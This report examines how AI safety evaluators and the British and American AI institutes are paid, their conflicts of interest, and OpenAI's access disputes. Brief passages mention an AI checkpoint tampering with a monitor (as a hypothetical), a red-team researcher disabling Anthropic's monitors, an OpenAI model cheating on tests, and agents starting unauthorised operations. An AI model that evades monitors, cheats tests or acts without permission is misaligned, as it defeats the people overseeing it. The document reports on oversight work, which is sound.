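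Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. For example, if Apollo found that a checkpoint had tampered with a monitor, it could publish that conclusion while OpenAI kept the logs secret. Readers would know that the evidence was missing but would have to trust Apollo's account of what it contained.

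Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of a careless or mistaken remark, but it also lets the company keep a true one out of the report when Apollo has no access to a written record of the facts.

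Apollo calls its right to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This right lets readers distinguish a clean result from one that Apollo could not check, but it does not give Apollo any more evidence.

### How payment can bias an honest evaluator

An evaluator can favour a client without falsifying anything, because testing involves many judgements. If an evaluator reads 100 records of a model at work and finds three clear cases of deception and seven doubtful ones, it could defend a deception rate of 3% or 10%. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may settle on the lower figure and sincerely believe it. Evaluators make similar choices about how hard to push a model during a test, when to stop looking and how strongly to word a warning.

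Repeat business gives the evaluator a reason to make these choices in the client's favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to wonder whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. The potential loss can be large for a small firm. If a developer orders four audits a year at $500,000 each, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points, the report reduces the evaluator's expected income for the next year by $500,000, the full fee for one audit.

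An evaluator has more reason to want a good result if it also sells consulting or other services to the same client. Accenture is so large that it could probably lose Anthropic's evaluation fee without much trouble. But it also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's tools, and those businesses might hesitate if Accenture's own evaluators called the models dangerous.

Some evaluators have become more commercial as demand has grown. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, because it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet the demand for its research and tests. It also set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. A company like this can raise money and hire faster, but the frontier developers it assesses may also be good customers for its products. Apollo says its new governance rules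 will keep it true to its mission.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outside work that checks a developer's safety claims from work that adds skills or staff to the developer's own efforts. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mostly of the second kind, since it will help researchers find faults during training. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it has limited value as an independent check.

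Owning shares in an evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But employees who own shares in an evaluator could become rich if a client bought it, so they might not want to ruin the chance of another offer.

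People also move between evaluators and developers, and the field is small enough for many of them to know one another. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism of it, even if OpenAI pays the evaluator's employer nothing.

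A company can affect how much evaluators find out by controlling their access, even if it doesn't pay them. METR accepted no payment for its part in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, but they had to rely on its goodwill for every extra day. They had so much material to read that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

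Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" because an evaluator that rejects a developer's terms gets no access, while the developer can invite another evaluator. He thinks this would change only if the law required evaluations and specified how extensive they should be.

### What better contracts can fix

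Evaluators and developers have several answers to the charge that payment corrupts the findings. The simplest is to agree on the whole fee before testing starts and pay it whatever the result. OpenAI's earlier terms and the researchers' letter both rule out payment that depends on results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, at almost no cost. But evaluators may still want to please the developer, because a fixed fee for this year's audit does not guarantee a contract next year. A multi-year contract that the developer could not cancel after a bad report would do more.

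The right to publish also helps, because a developer gains less from a friendly evaluator if outsiders can read the methods and spot lenient choices. Apollo's right to publish unfavourable conclusions is therefore a real protection, though OpenAI can remove evidence that outsiders would need to check those conclusions. Delays before publication are harder to judge. Publishing a way round a model's safeguards before the developer has blocked it could help criminals, but if the delay lasts beyond the model's release, customers and officials learn of the problem too late to object to the release.

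An evaluator with several clients depends less on each one. If it had five equal clients, losing one would cut its revenue by 20%, whereas losing its only client would cut off all of it. Anthropic's agreement lets Accenture work for other developers, which should help a little. But frontier AI has only a few possible clients, and all of them might avoid an evaluator known for harsh reports.

OpenAI's rules for the pilot also cover conflict disclosures, "cool off periods" and dispute resolution. In other kinds of auditing, a cooling-off period makes auditors wait before taking a job with a company they have audited, so that they have less reason to please it. Strict rules of this kind would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

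None of these measures changes who selects the evaluator. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes government-licensed verifiers, told CNBC that evaluators dependent on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". If a third party appointed and paid evaluators, they would no longer win more work from a developer by writing a lenient report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from a central pool and factories could not choose them.

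### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

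Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety out of public view. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account, saying that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It also said that it considered working closely with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work.

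The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have believed they were helping an agreed investigation while OpenAI believed they had shared more than its rules allowed. The public statements do not describe what the researchers shared in enough detail to settle whether the dismissals were fair.

Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious. Embedded evaluators need staff to explain records and point out things the evaluators would not have thought to request. These employees depend on the developer for their salaries and often for shares in the company. If they are unsure what they may safely tell an outsider, most will probably say less, and even an evaluator with independent funding would lose information. Written protection for employees who speak to evaluators in good faith would address this more directly than changing who pays the evaluator.

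### The dispute over employee-like access

Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. All three dismissed researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn of a concern that never reached a formal report. Mowshowitz's main objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded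 evaluator.

METR's assignment is an example of the narrower scope. In October METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was "less expansive" than the proposal. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and with the access OpenAI has agreed to. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depended on agreement about its scope.

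OpenAI has replied to some of these points. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told NPR in a statement that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally.

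OpenAI has fair reasons to restrict an outsider's access. Internal messages can contain legal advice, private information about staff, and designs that a rival would like to steal, and OpenAI cannot easily limit what a person remembers after leaving. But an ordinary employee poses some of the same risks, and Altman compared the promised access to an employee's. OpenAI could have explained why that promise was impractical.

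The assessors support part of the criticism. According to EconoTimes, Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-level access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in December that OpenAI had treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had earlier called the pilot an ambitious first step, but said the terms did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

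Apollo complained in public while still working inside OpenAI, which is evidence that an evaluator chosen by the developer won't always stay quiet. It also suggests that an evaluator may take a limited assignment in the hope of better access later. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their first assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions.

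## Evaluators funded by donations: METR and AVERI

METR could assess OpenAI's models without charging a fee because donors pay for nearly all of its work. Donors also support AVERI, a newer non-profit that promotes standards for audits and leaves most of the auditing to others. Neither takes cash from frontier AI companies, but AVERI, unlike METR, accepts donations from some of their employees.

### How METR's income grew

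METR began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard. The team, then known as ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It became a separate non-profit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

METR's first large award came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED. The group includes the Gates Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the award at about $38 million for joint work with the American research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. RAND would mainly study how people could misuse AI, and METR would study what models could do on their own. RAND (2024) said the two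 would test each new generation of frontier models before release and share their methods so that newer evaluators could start more cheaply.

The $17 million was a commitment, which donors can pay over several years. METR's tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, reports $13.6 million in contributions. That is less than $17 million, so METR can't have counted the whole commitment as income that year. Adding the two figures would probably count some of the money twice.

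METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, and earned nothing from selling services. It finished the year with $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate. The data firm Impala, in *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, puts the largest grant of 2024 at more than $4.5 million, or about a third of METR's income. It lists ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among the grantors. The last two largely pass on other people's money, so the list may not identify the original donors.

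In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million in 2026 for each of three lines of work: assessing risk across the industry, measuring what models can do, and testing the software that monitors them. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times the $15 million it had sought.

| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
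|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About $17 million | METR's share of the Audacious Project commitment |
| Calendar year 2024 | $13.6 million | Contributions in METR's tax filing |
| Calendar year 2026 | About $15 million | Money METR sought for three lines of work |
| Six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | New commitments from donors |

If donors paid the $71 million over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year. If they paid it over five years, METR would receive about $14 million a year, hardly more than in 2024.

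METR's costs have also risen. It had about 35 employees in 2026, and its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. If every employee earned the middle of that range and salaries were still half of all spending, METR would spend about $25 million a year, and the new commitments would last just under three years. Operations staff probably earn less than researchers, which would make the money last longer, but METR also hopes to grow.

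### Whose money METR accepts

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule excludes people who may own shares in the companies METR assesses and could lose money after a damaging report. It does not mention former employees, who may also own shares.

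METR's published list of supporters is fairly broad. Besides the Audacious Project, it includes:

- The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard, Sijbrandij, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Astralis foundations.
- Individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm, and named donors such as Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston, David Farhi and Steve Newman.
- Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool gifts from many people.
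- Donors who follow recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, which also works with METR as a partner.

The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether the biggest donor supplies a tenth of METR's money or half. METR also treats some financial information as sensitive. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts subjects, including funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of secrecy.

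A small part of METR's income is payment for work. Under a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, METR gives technical help on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. The contract could make METR reluctant to criticise the Office, but the Office has no frontier models of its own for METR to evaluate.

### What free model credits mean for independence

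The one valuable thing METR accepts from developers is "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are small pieces of text, and companies measure and charge for the use of a model by the token. Barnes noted that several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating one of their models.

The credits could save METR a lot of money. METR set a limit of $10,000 for each run in its test of research skill, so 100 runs at that limit would cost $1 million. A company that stopped the credits after a harsh report could force METR to cut its research or find more money. But METR has $71 million in new commitments and could probably pay for much of its use of public models.

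For tests before release, the developer's permission matters more than who pays for the tokens. Free tokens for METR's everyday engineering are harder to justify, because METR could buy them like any other customer. Publishing the value of each company's credits every year would make the conflict of interest easier to judge.

METR has published unwelcome findings about companies that give it free tokens. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a rogue AI model would. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. METR also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests. These reports are good evidence that free tokens don't stop METR from reporting problems. They are weaker evidence that METR doesn't do smaller favours, such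 as softening a phrase in a summary, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

### The difficulty of hiring

METR competes with frontier companies for staff. Barnes explained that companies' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to employ researchers who could have worked on such training. In her earlier appeal for donations, she wrote that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

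METR has since raised its pay. In 2024 it paid the employees listed in its tax filing at most $243,560, although several also received money from a related organisation. The lowest salary in the 2026 advertisement is higher than that, and Business Standard cites other METR advertisements offering up to $503,000. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. Unlike a non-profit, a developer can also offer shares, which may be worth far more than the salary.

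By September 2026, hiring had replaced money as METR's main obstacle. Business Standard, relaying a Business Insider interview, reported that METR had raised substantial funds but was struggling to hire enough researchers, which Barnes blamed on a lack of talent. Ten more researchers at $350,000 each would cost $3.5 million a year in salaries, which METR could apparently afford.

Even so, METR credited its donors when it hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and several of its own contractors in the first half of 2026. But its workload also grew. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes Barnes calling METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. She said METR was struggling to build tests fast enough, read all of developers' safety claims, and do all the assessments companies and governments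 request.

If METR hires a safety researcher from another non-profit, METR can do more, but the field as a whole gains little. A donor who wants more evaluation may therefore have to pay for training researchers as well as for their salaries.

### Access that donors cannot buy

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 evaluations, reviews and investigations from March 2023 to September 2026. It marks three as having no company involvement, all of them on DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. It marks the other 19 as partnerships, for which METR depended on a developer's cooperation even though it accepted no compensation.

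METR had little control over its early evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations and asks readers not to call them audits. Under confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to make its findings public. OpenAI also did not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) or test the final released version.

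By 2026 METR had much better access. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and examine private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's account, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR can assess only the companies that agree to take part.

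Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, announcing that six METR employees would work in its offices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they received company laptops and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require METR to remove sensitive material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

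Anthropic gives this level of access only to evaluators in the top of three tiers, and METR was the only one in that tier. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI gave METR less access than it asked for, although the same donors were paying for its work.

Evaluators' access to internal models also depends on keeping secrets safe, which costs money, and donors seldom see the results of that spending. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A more serious theft could make every developer less willing to share internal models.

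### AVERI's money and its reasons

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) announced its launch in January 2026. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, cofounded it after seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. AVERI does not appear to have published a newer total. The full budget is $6.5 million a year, or about $460,000 per person, so the $7.5 million would support the planned staff for about 14 months. At the same cost per person, it would support the seven team members AVERI named at its launch for more than two years.

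AVERI wants to make independent audits of frontier AI effective and universal. Brundage told Kahn that it was a think tank and was "not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers". He expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do most of the auditing. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for some pilot audits to show that the work can be done. Leaving regular audits to others also avoids a conflict of interest, because an organisation that both wrote the standards and sold the audits could write standards that favoured its own services.

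AVERI's staff helped to write AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". A "gold standard" would need to settle practical questions, such as when a company should show auditors how it trained a model and whether auditors should work on the company's own laptops. AVERI is also developing tools that could make audits cheaper. One of them, BenchRisk, assesses the quality of a benchmark. An auditor could use it to vouch for the quality of a company's private tests without publishing their contents.

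AVERI's named donors include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company (which insures AI systems) and Geoff Ralston, who also gives to METR. Several current and former employees of frontier companies, none of them executives, have also donated. No donor supplies a majority of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free model credits. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) summarises AVERI's policy as accepting credits but no cash from frontier developers.

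Brundage defends the employees' gifts, telling Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. The conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at METR, which regularly publishes findings about particular companies. Employees who give to AVERI cannot expect favorable treatment of products it does not assess. The risk would grow if AVERI's pilot audits became regular work, or if a donor's employer stood to gain from a weaker standard.

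Brundage says the insurer donated because audits can check whether companies follow the standards it writes. It therefore has a commercial interest in AVERI's success. An insurer that pays for failures should want audits that find them, but mainly the kinds its policies cover. Fathom has an interest too, because it promotes government licensing of private verifiers. These interests are a reason to read AVERI's recommendations alongside those of people who would have to pay for the audits, but they don't make its research wrong.

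### How donors choose what to fund

A donor can influence testing before it starts, by deciding which proposals to fund. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, called for proposals for grants that would typically range from $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Universities, non-profits, companies and people hoping to found an organisation could apply with a short outline, although companies faced a higher bar. The donor aimed to reply within two weeks.

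The call covered three subjects: new tests, the science of testing, and ways for outsiders to get secure access to models. A new test had to meet five requirements:

- **Relevance:** It had to measure an ability that could contribute to a global catastrophe, meaning harm on an enormous scale.
- **Agents:** It had to give the model a goal to pursue over many steps, with no human guidance along the way.
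- **Validity:** A high score had to mean that the model could do the real task, and a low score that it could not.
- **Difficulty:** The tasks would probably have to challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer.
- **Scientific practice:** Researchers had to document their methods and keep some questions private, so that a model could not learn the answers in training.

Open Philanthropy was most interested in four abilities: automating AI research, mastering unfamiliar contests against opponents, undermining human oversight, and attacking computer systems. It would consider others if the applicant could explain how they might lead to a catastrophe. It also preferred direct tests of danger to tests of general skill. For example, it would favor a proposal to measure whether a model can break into a network over one to measure how well the model writes code.

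Easy tests can help rule out danger, but Open Philanthropy required tests hard enough that passing them would be strong evidence of a serious risk. It had seen earlier tests quickly lose their value. When FrontierMath first appeared, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems, and OpenAI soon reported 25% for its o3 model.

Governments also use some tests that donors chose to fund. The British and American AI institutes used LAB-Bench and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Donors can therefore influence official testing through grants without having a formal role in it.

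Some grants are much larger than those in the call. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. An institute that relies this heavily on one donor has a reason to study what that donor finds important, even if the donor never asks it to.

### Do like-minded donors narrow the tests?

Critics of this system object that a few donors with similar beliefs decide which dangers get tested. The measured concentration of funders gives this objection some support. A researcher who wanted to study whether chatbots worsen depression or treat job applicants unfairly would have had little chance of funding under the 2025 call's rules for new tests. Researchers learn which subjects attract money, and some will choose their questions accordingly. The public may then hear much more about rogue AI than about harms that are already common.

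Bass (2026) makes a harsher version of the argument in a hostile post on X. He calls the network of evaluators, donors and AI safety groups an "ideological monoculture" whose members move from one organisation to another. He also claims that METR depends on a foundation with a large holding of Anthropic shares, and so is effectively on Anthropic's payroll. That foundation, Good Ventures, is not on METR's published list of funders, and METR takes no money from Anthropic. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so Good Ventures could still support METR indirectly. Bass's point about shared beliefs does not depend on his claim about shares, and is more plausible.

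METR answers in *Why donate?* that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors". Pew and Packard are large foundations with many interests outside AI, and they would be hard to fit into a single ideological group. Donors focused on catastrophes can also argue that they fill a gap, because customers and lawsuits mostly push companies to test for more common faults. Open Philanthropy's call did not require applicants to believe that disaster was near. It presented better tests as useful to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, and accepted research on the science of testing that had no direct link to catastrophe.

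METR also publishes results that would disappoint donors who wanted only alarming findings. One of its experiments found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small operation without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

This defends METR's honesty better than it defends its choice of what to test. An evaluator can report every result fairly and still neglect important questions because nobody offered to fund work on them. More donors would help only if they wanted different things tested, since a new donor who adopted the same list of threats would mostly fund more of the same tests.

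## Government budgets: the British and American AI institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are public bodies that test frontier AI models. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs fees from the companies it assesses or grants from donors. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26, while CAISI has received about $10 million a year since 2024. British ministers plan AISI's budget for several years and can add to it in a single announcement, whereas Congress must decide on CAISI's funding every year.

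### Britain's multi-year settlement

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier AI, with £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The institute now depends on a multi-year settlement, in which the Treasury sets how much each department may spend and the department divides its share among its programmes. In its October 2025 plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million over those four years. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* presents the £240 million as money the institute received in 2025, which overstates its funding for that year several times over.

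A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise. The table below uses an inflation rate of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target. It also includes the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards of measurement and appears one line above the institute in DSIT's plan.

| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cash | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −9% |
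| AISI, in 2025/26 prices | 66 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 | −16% |
| National Measurement System, cash | 130 | 131 | 139 | 143 | 145 | +12% |
| National Measurement System, in 2025/26 prices | 130 | 128.4 | 133.6 | 134.8 | 134.0 | +3% |

At 2% inflation, the institute's £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26. At 3%, it would buy what £53.3 million bought, 19% less than the original £66 million. To keep the budget in line with 2% inflation, DSIT would have had to give the institute about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than it planned. The loss could be larger if pay for AI specialists keeps rising as fast as it has at METR.

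DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk science, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million a year, and DSIT promised to look for chances to give it more. The institute's funding, by contrast, reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations", according to a footnote in the budget. DSIT therefore planned to keep the institute about the same size while models improved and tests became more expensive. Even that is hard to reconcile with a 9% cut in cash terms, unless the 2025/26 budget included one-off costs.

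The plan also did not guarantee the institute the money. DSIT calls its figures "a guide" and can move funds between years, take them from programmes that underspend, and reduce funding for work that disappoints. Even so, a four-year planning figure lets the institute offer researchers long contracts, or agree to rent computing power for several years, without waiting for politicians to vote on its budget each autumn.

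### The extra £120 million

The institute's budget stayed flat for about a year, until the government announced an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with growing concern over the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

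Press accounts of the Budget do not give the years that the £120 million covers, so its effect is hard to judge. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. At 2% inflation, £100 million in the last of those years would be worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices, 40% more than the institute had at the start. If it all arrives in one year, the institute will have to spend most of it on equipment and short contracts, because it could not keep paying new permanent staff once its budget fell back to £60 million.

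The purpose of the money is also a little uncertain. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the Treasury said the institute would use the money to develop standards that guard against AI's risks. Writing standards requires some testing, but the institute could write many of them without examining more models before their release.

The institute gets 29% of the new money for AI security, which totals at least £415 million according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK. The largest item is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents act against their instructions. The unit will probably try to hire many of the same people as the institute.

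OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. That is twice what the government is spending on the initiative's new laboratory, although the contribution is not cash and may cost the companies much less than its market value. The credits do not go to AISI, but the government will still be receiving substantial help from two companies whose models AISI tests. A minister who relies on that help may be less eager to publicise a bad result.

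The Treasury presented the package partly as a way to promote the use of AI. Its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that protection against new threats will give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt the technology. techUK had asked for more money for the institute before the Budget. Companies that sell AI have good reason to support public testing while it reassures their customers, but they might be less supportive if the institute's findings began to delay their products.

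### How Congress sets the American budget

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. A briefing by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, sets out the stages through which NIST gets its money:

1. NIST and the Commerce Department draft a request, and the White House budget office reviews it.
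2. The president sends a budget to Congress.
3. Committees in the House and the Senate each write their own version.
4. Both chambers agree on a single text and the president signs it.
5. The executive branch reviews NIST's plan for spending the money.

The US fiscal year starts on 1 October. If Congress has not passed the year's spending bills by then, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level. If it does neither, much of the government shuts down. NIST works on several budgets at once. In the summer of 2026 it was spending one year's money, waiting for Congress to decide the next year's, and drafting a request for the year after that.

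For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST as a whole, according to MeriTalk, but a House subcommittee proposed an increase to $1.28 billion. *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025) reported that a Senate committee approved $1.6 billion in July 2025. A record 43-day shutdown followed in the autumn. President Trump signed the final law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026).

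The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the result as a rejection of the administration's cuts. NIST received $1.847 billion, up from $1.157 billion in 2025, but according to Gates and Szakal, $663 million of the new total was for particular projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

The statement that accompanied the law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was to expand its AI work through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI much less and still followed the instructions. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI did get $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. At 2%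 inflation, that bought about 4% less than in 2024.

### The plan to more than double the centre's budget

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the president asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget and cut the rest of NIST's. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would cut the laboratory programmes by 14%, to $729.2 million, and end a $175 million programme for small manufacturers. Artificial intelligence is the only programme that would grow, from $56 million to $73 million, and all of the increase would go to CAISI. Quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their budgets. The biotechnology cut could make CAISI's work harder, because the president also wants the centre to test models for biological threats, and NIST's biologists would be the obvious people to consult.

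Several figures for the centre's budget are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress told NIST to spend through CAISI in 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's own starting figure for the centre |
| About $15 million | The $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan |
| $27 million | The 2027 plan in NIST's budget submission |
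| $28 million | The 2027 plan in Gates and Szakal's briefing |

The $27 million and $28 million figures for the centre describe the same 2027 request from the president, but they count inflation differently. The budget submission first raises NIST's AI budget for 2026 from $56 million to $56.947 million to cover rising costs, then adds $16.053 million to reach $73 million. It rounds that increase to $16 million and adds it to the centre's $11 million to get $27 million. Gates and Szakal instead add the full $17 million rise from $56 million to $73 million, which gives $28 million. They seem to have credited the centre with about $0.9 million that the submission treats as inflation across all of NIST's AI work.

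NIST's starting figure of $11 million is slightly above the limit in Congress's instructions, perhaps because NIST added some of its other AI money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan lets the centre do more for two years but gives it no lasting income. The plan would raise the centre's spending by about 80% from $15 million, or more than double it from $11 million.

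NIST intends to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The plan adds 34 posts, including ten for research and evaluation scientists and two for specialists in attacking computer systems. Because of vacancies, NIST expects these posts to provide the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Pay and benefits would take a little under a third of the new money, and the rest would go mostly to contracts, equipment and services.

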